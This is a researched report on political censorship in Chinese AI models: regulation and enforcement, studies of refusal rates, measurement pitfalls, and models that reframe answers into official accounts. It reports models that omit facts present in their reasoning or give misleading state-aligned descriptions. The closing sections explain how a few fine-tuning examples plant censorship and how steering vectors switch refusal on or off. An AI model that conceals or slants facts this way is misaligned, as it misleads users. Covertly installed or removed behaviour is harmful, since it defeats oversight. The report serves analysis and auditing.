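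The input filters of every service except Baidu-Chat were very consistent. If they stopped a question once, they stopped it on all five attempts. In Chinese, all four stopped a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June. Output filters were erratic because a model words its answer differently each time and may not always use a forbidden term. They blocked a question at least once in 349 cases, but on every attempt in only 29 of those. An outsider who asks a question once can therefore easily miss an output filter.

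When the services searched the web, they used some sites that people in mainland China cannot open, including Wikipedia and the New York Times. DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it did not search but only 22% when it completed a search. Words on foreign pages may have triggered its filter, though DeepSeek may also have searched more often on the most sensitive questions.

### Enforcement

The regulator enforces its rules partly through publicised campaigns called "Clear and Bright". One, begun in April 2025, targeted the misuse of AI. By June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and closed nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). In Shanghai, officials directed the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping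 company PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Xiaohongshu and Bilibili responded by opening channels for users to report harmful AI content.

Most of the targets the authorities described were not political. They included apps that digitally undress people and the cloning of faces and voices without permission. Shanghai's list also included unregistered AI services, so filing is more than a formality. The published totals do not show how often officials punished a company for a chatbot's political answer, so they are poor evidence of how strictly the state enforces Article 4.

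A larger campaign in 2026 affected model developers more directly. By early July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine open-source datasets, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). The regulator also named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek among the companies that had tightened their practices. Removing the datasets may matter more than removing the products, because the contents and gaps of a public dataset affect every model trained on it.

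### Weights published for download abroad

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts research and development that does not reach that public. The Measures therefore seem not to cover a Chinese company that publishes weights for foreigners and offers nothing in China, or a Brazilian firm that runs those weights for Brazilian customers.

Companies often apply the domestic restrictions to foreign users too. Ablove and colleagues repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same input blocking by DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao. Downloaded models don't include those filters but keep the restrictions learned in training. A developer could train a separate, uncensored version for export, but it would have to pay for that work, and copies could get back into China.

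Beijing's debate about open releases in 2026 was mostly about security and technological advantage. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, though some observers took it as a commitment to open weights. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

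Webster doubts that officials' fear of dissidents will end open releases. The best models need expensive hardware, the state already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach people, and some political constraints are trained into the weights. Webster thinks officials are more likely to turn against open releases because models can be useful for cyberattacks.

The first formal controls fit that prediction. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Technology already released as open source is exempt. The ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases once the controls take effect, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Companies would need a licence to install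 a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to sell foreigners access through an app or a programming interface.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 23 October, according to a state-media account quoted in Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. A securities analyst told Cailian Press that it had become clearer how companies can take general-purpose open models abroad, even as the state tightened control of sensitive technology.

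Under the announcement, exporters mainly report the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected price. The announcement does not mention a model's political answers. But officials could later use registration to ask about those answers, and Chinese developers already know how to supply the test results.

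## How often do Chinese models refuse political questions, and is regulation the cause?

Chinese companies write the questions for their own compliance tests, so outside researchers have had to write their own. The refusal rates they report for Chinese models range from 10% to almost 90%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as a refusal.

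### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu ran the most careful of these comparisons, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot) with five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2).

Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that earlier research had found censors removing from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. This gave them a record of what Beijing suppresses, so they did not need to guess. But their refusal rates therefore describe hard cases, and an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals.

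The researchers asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they could not get that many from Ernie Bot. Repetition matters because a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. To count refusals, they searched replies of up to 100 characters for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and language-model judgements more than 90% of the time.

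| Model | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals is too large for the counting method to explain. Even ChatGLM refused more than three times as often as the American model with the highest refusal rate, which was, surprisingly, the "uncensored" Llama 2. Some of Llama 2's answers may have been counted as refusals when it simply lacked the information, because the list of phrases used to count refusals includes "I do not know".

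The accuracy results are less clear. Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and had been arrested. By this measure, BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the GPT models, and only DeepSeek was clearly much worse. But refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate, since BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and still had an inaccuracy rate of 8%. If the percentages are shares of all replies, BaiChuan answered about 40 of every 100 questions and got 8 of those, or one in five, completely wrong. DeepSeek would have got about a third of its answers completely wrong.

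The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Short answers can be good, but they have less room for facts a censor would want omitted.

### Is regulation the cause?

Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, and Chinese models refuse political questions. But differences in training text, customers or resources could also cause these refusals, and Pan and Xu tried to separate the explanations in three ways.

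If gaps in Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, a Chinese model should answer far more freely in English. All the models, including the American ones, refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese-language text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence against training data in general as the cause, because a model can use what it learned in one language to answer in another, and a developer can filter its English text too.

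Other researchers disagree about how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, reports that DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. But *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, reports a large effect when Chinese models were asked about other countries' politics. Significant use of the Chinese government's framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Both tests counted official messaging as well as refusals, so neither directly contradicts Pan and Xu.

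Pan and Xu's best evidence comes from the 30 of their 145 questions that covered subjects the state discusses openly, such as regulations and top leaders. If weak technology or different customer demand explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused these questions about as often as the rest. They refused them much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank, so their refusals follow what the state considers sensitive.

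Pan and Xu chose the 30 using their own judgement, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each topic. Topics that pass this check also tend to have plenty of Chinese text for a model to learn from, so a model trained on little text about the other topics might show a similar pattern. The state would still be responsible, because its censors removed the text, but the cause would be decades of web censorship rather than the rules on AI. However, a model trained on little text about a subject often invents an answer, whereas these models apologised and declined, which looks more like something developers trained them to do.

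The timing evidence is much weaker. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused 10% of the time. The Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60% of the time, while the American models barely changed. But only one Chinese model in the comparison predates the rules, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Its developers could also have read the draft rules, which the regulator had published that April.

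Three years after the Measures took effect, the evaluation company Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a newer model in the ChatGLM family, whether China violates human rights. According to *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the model said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academics. One answer doesn't establish a refusal rate, but it suggests that ChatGLM's low rate may have had as much to do with its developer as with its release date.

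The strongest evidence that regulation matters comes from reports of the state checking political answers and companies changing their systems to satisfy it, rather than from refusal rates. According to the regulator's own account of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the systems they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which describes specialised teams from the regulator auditing models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

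It is still unknown how much of the 60% or the 36% comes from this pressure. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and does not establish a causal link. The four Chinese models differ from the five American ones in their owners, data, budgets, customers and governing law, and nine models are too few to adjust for all these differences. A better test would follow one company's models before and after a change in the rules, with the training data held constant. Another would compare a company's version for the Chinese public with its version for a country without such rules. Still, the law, the record of enforcement and the subjects of the refusals are consistent with one another, and it would be surprising if regulation were not a major cause.

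Pan and Xu queried the models through a programming interface, not consumer apps, so their figures may also miss some of what Chinese users experience. In manual tests, they saw Ernie Bot tell the user to change the subject and then erase the conversation. They also kept the wording of each question fixed, although calling the artist Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" might well change the answer. Some refusals go beyond politics. DeepSeek, for example, declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

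### Refusing to discuss politicians at home

If states shape refusals, models from different countries should avoid different people. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analysed 156,486 replies to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The replies came from 14 models or model configurations, each tested in the official United Nations languages it supported, up to six in all.

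Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, far below Pan and Xu's figures for Chinese models. This is to be expected, because the list covers the whole world and most of the people on it are of no interest to censors. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about anyone else. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about people born in Russia, and their refusal rates were very high in Russian.

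Baidu's Ernie didn't fit the pattern: it seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts that most other models mentioned, so a count of refusals alone would make it look open. DeepSeek and Qwen were also most likely to refuse in Arabic, which is hard to explain as a policy aimed at a Chinese audience. Noels and colleagues studied only about 57 people born in China, a group that mixes officials with their opponents.

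In their results, Google's Gemini refused questions most often about people from the United States and other developed countries when its default safety filters were on. No American licensing rule requires this, and a company worried about saying something false or defamatory about politicians in its main markets could produce the same pattern without government pressure. A concentration of refusals about a model's home country therefore suggests that a state may be involved but doesn't prove it. The case is stronger for China, which also has a published law and a record of enforcement.

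The way each model refused gives some idea of whether the restriction is in the model or in a filter outside it. DeepSeek sometimes returned an error instead of an answer, and the Russian models often gave a preset message. Noels and colleagues take both as signs of an outside filter. Qwen's refusals varied in wording, which suggests that they came from the model's training.

### The audits of late 2026

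The newest models Pan and Xu studied date from 2025, and Chinese developers have released several generations since. A series of audits appeared in autumn 2026, many of them about Qwen.

On 2 October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described new research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS News called the model "programmed for censorship". Examples like this show that a fact is missing from an answer, but not how often this happens or who wanted the fact left out. Calling the model "programmed" assumes an answer to the second question.

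The German company Aleph Alpha published a test of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. The remaining 59% to 83% combines refusals with answers that repeated official doctrine or changed the subject, so it is not a refusal rate.

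At the end of October, Interpretic AI released results from testing Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, on Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Another language model labelled 98 of the 113 answers on politically sensitive questions (86.7%) as censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026).

Interpretic has an interest in that number, because a worse result for the original Qwen makes its own modified version look better. It released that version on 31 October, and the same test found only 4 censored answers (3.5%) from it. In describing the test, Interpretic doesn't name the judge or say whether anyone checked the judge's decisions by hand. It published no paper or code for the modification, and it cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. By 1 November, anoni.net had found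 no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

Days later, Nous Research, another company that modifies Qwen, published the closest thing to a second measurement. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of the same Qwen3.8-27B trained further to "reinforce Western values". Nous tested the models on 803 prompts in seven categories of values. According to Razzaq (2026), writing for the technology news site MarkTechPost, 22% of the original model's answers were propaganda. That is about a quarter of Interpretic's figure, even though Nous has the same incentive to make the original model look bad. The result doesn't replicate Interpretic's, because Nous asked different questions and counted something different.

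A third company, Hirundo, reported 46.6% for a Qwen coding model on 500 questions it wrote itself. According to anoni.net, that figure covers censorship, bias and propaganda together. Hirundo, too, publishes a modified version, which scored 4.0%.

### How one model can score 8% or 75%

Reported refusal rates can differ widely even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, 60 about subjects the Chinese state suppresses and 40 about ordinary political facts.

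In Chinese, the model refuses 15 of the sensitive questions, answers 30 with the official account and answers 15 properly. It also refuses one of the ordinary questions and gives the official account for three. In English, it refuses eight sensitive questions and gives the official account for 16, and among the ordinary questions it gives the official account for two. The researcher can now report any of these eight rates:

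| What the researcher counts | Which questions | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by keyword | All 100 | 16% | 8% |
| Refusals found by keyword | The 60 sensitive ones | 25% | 13% |
| Refusals and official accounts found by a judge model | All 100 | 49% | 26% |
| Refusals and official accounts found by a judge model | The 60 sensitive ones | 75% | 40% |

Interpretic used methods close to those behind the 75% figure. It asked in Chinese, reported only the sensitive questions and had a model judge the answers. Leaving out the less sensitive questions can by itself raise the rate considerably. If Qwen had answered all 32 of the omitted questions freely, its 98 censored answers would have been 68% of the full 145. Pan and Xu's rates cover all 145 questions. If DeepSeek had refused none of the 30 less sensitive ones, its 36% rate would rise to about 45% on the other 115.

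DeepSeek's 36% and Qwen's 86.7% measure different things, so they don't show that Chinese models refuse more than twice as often as they did in 2025. Pan and Xu counted short apologies, while Interpretic's judge decided whether an answer was "censored", which could include a long, fluent answer that repeats the official position.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a measured refusal rate can depend on what counts as a refusal. Naseh and colleagues sorted R1's replies to roughly 10,030 questions, all of which trigger its built-in restrictions. They found that 2.7% of the replies were explicit refusals and 97.3% were stock passages favourable to China. A search for apologies would have found about 270 restricted replies and missed more than 9,700.

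A judge model can recognise such passages, but it also makes errors. In Noels and colleagues' study, the judge recorded a refusal when Gemini answered a question about Michael Collins by explaining that an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut shared that name. The judge's instructions also affect the results. Those in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* list agreeing with the Communist Party's ideals, refusing controversial topics and omitting key information as possible forms of bias. A judge given that list will probably find more bias than one asked only whether the model answered. Keyword searches are cruder, but anyone can rerun them and get the same count.

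The choice of questions can even make an American model look like a Chinese one. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the older question set, which Naseh and colleagues rejected because it contained too many harmful requests. An auditor who gave that set only to Chinese models could have reported a refusal rate above 80% and attributed it to Chinese regulation. Naseh and colleagues' cleaned-up set avoids this problem, but it can't be used to measure R1's refusal rate because they kept only questions that R1 had failed to answer freely.

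A refusal rate is weak evidence of a state's influence unless models from other countries have been asked the same questions in the same language, with refusals counted the same way. Pan and Xu's 36% rate for DeepSeek meets this standard, because GPT-4o was asked the same questions and refused none. Interpretic's 86.7% rate has only the company's own modified Qwen for comparison.

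## How do models withhold information without refusing?

Some answers leave out important facts without refusing the question, so a search for refusals misses them. Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine. According to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek's answer vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Such an answer can leave the reader ignorant of what happened even if it contains no false statements.

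Other answers describe the facts in official terms. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B a photograph of shaven-headed men sitting in rows behind barbed wire at a Xinjiang internment camp. The model called the place a "vocational skills education and training centre" and blamed foreign forces for other descriptions.

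A model can also make up a false answer instead of refusing. An older Qwen model described a column of tanks beside Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as a military parade, with spectators and an atmosphere of "celebration and unity". A small model might make this mistake without any political training, so one such error is weak evidence of political influence. A pattern of errors that favour the same government is better evidence.

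Answers like these fit Chinese policy, which aims to shape opinion as well as delete criticism. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes the Communist Party's policy of manipulating content, called "information guidance". Such answers also fit China's testing standard, which limits how often models may refuse.

### What disappeared between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its answers

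Qiu and colleagues, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its answers. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles that Chinese censors have suppressed. They also asked about 20 control topics unrelated to China, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II and internet censorship in Iran.

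R1 returned an error message or a blank reply for 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. Neither happened with the controls. Most of the 72 involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The legal system, politics and history were the most affected subjects, while technology and the environment were unaffected.

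The keyword test is crude because it counts an answer that discusses a protest using a synonym as suppression, but does not count one that repeats the keyword and omits everything important. Twenty controls are also too few. If control topics lost their keywords 11.1% of the time, a set of 20 would still show no losses about one time in ten. The share of keywords from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer is a finer measure and gives stronger evidence. It was significantly lower for the sensitive topics than for the controls.

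Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "government", "data", "facts" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers treat as a possible trace of propaganda because both words are common in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*.

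That comparison has two weaknesses. First, "innovation" is also common in ordinary business writing. Second, the words missing from R1's answers include "comment", "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may sometimes have treated the reasoning as a draft to review. If so, part of the difference in vocabulary comes from giving the two models different tasks.

### From refusing to giving the official account

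Yang and colleagues' August 2026 study tested nine small open-weight models that can read images. Seven are Chinese, and the other two are Llama from Meta and Pixtral from the French company Mistral. The researchers collected 200 photographs on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked each model to describe them in Chinese and in English. They also used altered images, and questions that named a subject without showing it, and collected 21,708 answers in total.

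Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each judged every answer. They scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's official narrative, so the researchers could track both across four generations of Qwen. The table gives Claude's scores.

| Model | Released | State-aligned answers | Refusals | Median answer length (characters, excluding refusals) |
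|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from refusal to reframing. The rise in state-aligned answers is large, and GPT-5.5's assessment also showed it. But the oldest model refused only 9.0% of the time, so official accounts replacing refusals can explain at most about a third of the 28-point increase. Most of it must come from questions the oldest model answered without promoting the official narrative.

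Some of those earlier answers may have been harmless only because the model didn't recognise the subject and so couldn't reframe it. Across all the models, 36.5% of answers were state-aligned when the researchers named a subject in text, compared with 9.8% when they showed a photograph of the same subject. Newer models may recognise more people and events, and their longer answers leave more room for commentary. The four models also differ in size and design, so the trend isn't proof that Alibaba changed its political training.

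### The separate effects of language and origin

Every model gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese than in English. Across all nine, Claude flagged 16.0% of the Chinese answers and 5.9% of the English ones. For Llama and Pixtral, the rate was 6.4% in Chinese and 1.6% in English, although neither developer has to satisfy China's regulator. Training data may be one reason. Fortune (2026) reports on research in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, a sign that they had learned from it in training. A question in Chinese may make a model draw more heavily on such text.

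The effect of a model's origin is less certain. Claude flagged 12.9% of answers from the Chinese models and 4.0% from the other two, a ratio of about 3.2. The ratio was 1.6 when GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and also 1.6 when three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The lower figure is more credible because Claude's errors exaggerate the gap. In that sample, Claude missed all six of the non-Chinese models' answers that the experts considered state-aligned, but only 17 of the Chinese models' 35. Two non-Chinese models are also too few to show how the two groups differ in general.

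There is some evidence that the gap is political. Claude's rates for the Chinese and non-Chinese models differed by 12.5 percentage points on photographs of subjects that China censors, but by only 3.2 points on political images that China permits, such as the standard portrait of Mao. GPT-5.5's scores show the same pattern, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Omission alone did not distinguish Chinese models from non-Chinese ones. About 83% of the Chinese models' answers lacked an expected fact or contained an error, and the non-Chinese models did slightly worse. The researchers had usually asked only for a description of a photograph, so many answers left out the history. But among answers that failed the accuracy test, 57% of the state-aligned ones contained invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the others.

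### Ten questions about Taiwan

A February 2026 test of 17 models seems to show the opposite language effect. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each model ten questions about Taiwan, such as who governs it, in English and in the traditional Chinese characters used there. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models each passed one fewer question in English than in Chinese.

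Ko suggests that developers deliberately tuned these models to spread Beijing's position abroad, but the evidence is thin. A one-question difference could easily be chance, and a fourth Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did better in English. Ko reports that DeepSeek Chat's gap is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046. But that calculation uses an approximation that is unreliable when only four questions differ, and the exact test gives 0.125. Ko also writes that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12.

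Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers personally, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases, so the public scoring rules are worth checking. An answer fails if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle". But it is hard to explain relations between Taiwan and China without mentioning that principle, and a model can mention it without endorsing it. Ko also treats phrases such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China" as a sign of contaminated training data, although they correctly attribute a view to the government that holds it. The complete failures are more convincing, because Qwen3 Max and R1 stated without attribution that Taiwan is part of China.

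### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, scores Chinese models on how far they agree with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It asks a model sensitive questions and checks each answer against a list of Party talking points. The model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of talking points that its answers agree with. An answer that agrees with one of four talking points scores 25%, so a model score of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the model's answers were propaganda.

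CAISI's most recent published scores appear to be those for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from December 2025. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about level with that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

An earlier round produced lower figures. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes CAISI's more striking summary, "4 times as many inaccurate and misleading" responses. Both can be true, because a rate four times that of the American models can still be low.

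CAISI expanded its questions and talking points between the two rounds and warns against comparing their scores, so the scores do not show a trend. Just Security nevertheless writes that CAISI found alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. The Kimi results contradict this, since Kimi matched the older R1-0528 in Chinese and scored lower in English. CAISI's 2026 reports on newer models don't settle the matter because they give no alignment scores. CAISI (2026) tested the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered abilities, security and safeguards.

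CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so it has a motive to make Chinese models look bad. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a contest between American and "adversary AI", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. However, CAISI also reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in three of the four languages tested.

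Outsiders can check only part of CAISI's work. CAISI describes its method in an earlier public report on DeepSeek, but that report doesn't cover what CAISI added later, and the Kimi announcement lists neither the questions nor the talking points. Without the full list, readers can't tell whether a talking point is false, disputed or true.

### Does political tuning make code less secure?

Political restrictions could also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%.

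CrowdStrike suggested that this could be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese rules. If a model learns to treat Tibet as a bad subject, it may do worse work whenever the word appears. But R1 might also write worse code for any unfamiliar setting. A fair test would compare many place names that are sensitive in China with equally obscure ones that are not. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from public concern about the problem.

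Hirundo's October 2026 test of a Qwen coding model also covered code security. Hirundo is promoting its own modified version of the model, so it gains if the original looks both censored and unsafe. Even if both faults are real, one may not cause the other, because models learn to program from public code, much of which contains security flaws. Testing for a causal link would require removing only the political restrictions and checking whether the model then wrote safer code for the same tasks.

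### Why reframing is hard to notice, and honest answers are easy to misjudge

Unlike a refusal, a reframed answer doesn't alert the user that something is missing, and most of it may be accurate. When Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B a march in memory of Tibetans who had burned themselves to death in protest, the model correctly described the placards, the names of the dead and the white scarves in about 900 characters. It then called the event separatist propaganda backed by "foreign anti-China forces". The accurate details could make that claim more believable to someone who knows little about Tibet.

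In the same study, a keyword search caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of state-aligned answers. The researchers did not test whether human readers notice the difference. They infer the danger from earlier research on misinformation. This is reasonable, but a reader who already knows about the camps in Xinjiang would probably recognise "training centre" as a euphemism.

Judges can also mistake an honest answer for propaganda. According to Ozerov, one of Vals AI's criteria for a "pro-China lean" is that an answer agrees with official positions. Suppose a user asks whether China has greatly reduced extreme poverty. The truthful answer is yes, which is also what the government says, so a judge applying that criterion could mark the model down for a correct answer. Training a model to score well on such a test might teach it to avoid true statements that favour China.

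Yang and colleagues guard against this by listing the facts that a good answer should include. Their judges were not supposed to flag an answer just because it matched the official position. Even so, pairs of human experts agreed on whether an answer was state-aligned in only 65% of cases, compared with 97% for whether it was a refusal.

The AI judges caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts flagged, so Yang and colleagues treat their published rates as minimums. That interpretation depends on the experts being right. The experts' instructions suggested asking whether official state media would need to edit the answer, and a bland description of a photograph could need no edits even if it promotes nothing. The AI judges had to support their labels with exact quotations, so readers can check the wording behind any label they doubt.

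## How little does it take to switch political censorship on or off?

Several companies publish modified versions of Qwen that they say answer political questions more freely. Researchers have both added restrictions to models and removed them, and have measured what else changed. Some did this by training the model further, and others by using a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that an operator can add or subtract while the model runs.

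### Installing censorship with thirty examples

Naseh and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and an existing set of 1,000 reasoning examples designed to improve such models. They added a few questions about Taiwan, each paired with one of DeepSeek-R1's stock answers, which state that the island has always belonged to China. They trained the model for five passes through the combined set, using four data-centre processors. Then they asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan and used GPT-4.1 to classify each answer as censored or not.

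Thirty examples about Taiwan, less than 3% of the training set, were enough to produce censored answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). Ten examples produced censored answers to 82% of the questions, or 84.5% when the researchers picked the ten to cover different aspects of the subject. The rate was highest, at 98.5%, when all ten examples had the same answer, a short apology for being unable to help. Naseh and colleagues think a fixed sentence is easier for a model to memorise. A fixed apology is also easier to write than an answer that gives an official account of the subject.

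The censored models still did well on standard tests. The table shows scores on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH 500 (a broader set of mathematics problems).

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 ordinary examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| The same, plus 10 censored ones | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
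| The same, plus 30 censored ones | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

The fair comparison is with the second row, because the ordinary examples alone improved the model. With thirty censored examples added, it scored 3.4 points lower on MATH 500, or 17 problems, and slightly higher on the other two tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so its 3.3-point gain is a single extra correct answer. The loss on MATH 500 may be real, because every version with censored examples scored below the version without them. But the loss did not grow with the number of censored examples, and a customer who chose models by their test scores would have no reason to suspect censorship.

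As the researchers added examples, the model also censored more answers about subjects other than Taiwan that are sensitive in China. It increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing out its reasoning, though those answers were not necessarily wrong. The model had apparently learned to do this from R1's stock replies, which come without any reasoning.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the base model was Chinese. Even a Japanese variant of Qwen had given 伊藤 and 高口 Beijing's account of Taiwan. The thirty examples may have strengthened an existing tendency that an American or French model would not have. The success of the plain apology is weak evidence against this, because a model can apologise without knowing Beijing's position. Repeating the test on Llama or Mistral would be an easy way to find out.

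### How a steering vector works

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, the list has 4,096 numbers. Prompts that the model is about to refuse tend to produce different activations from prompts that it is about to answer. The simplest steering vector is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length so that the result has length 1:

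$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

While the model writes its answer, the operator changes each activation *h* to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative coefficient α pushes the model towards answering, and a positive one pushes it towards refusing. Researchers also multiply α by a scale factor for each layer, which the following example leaves out.

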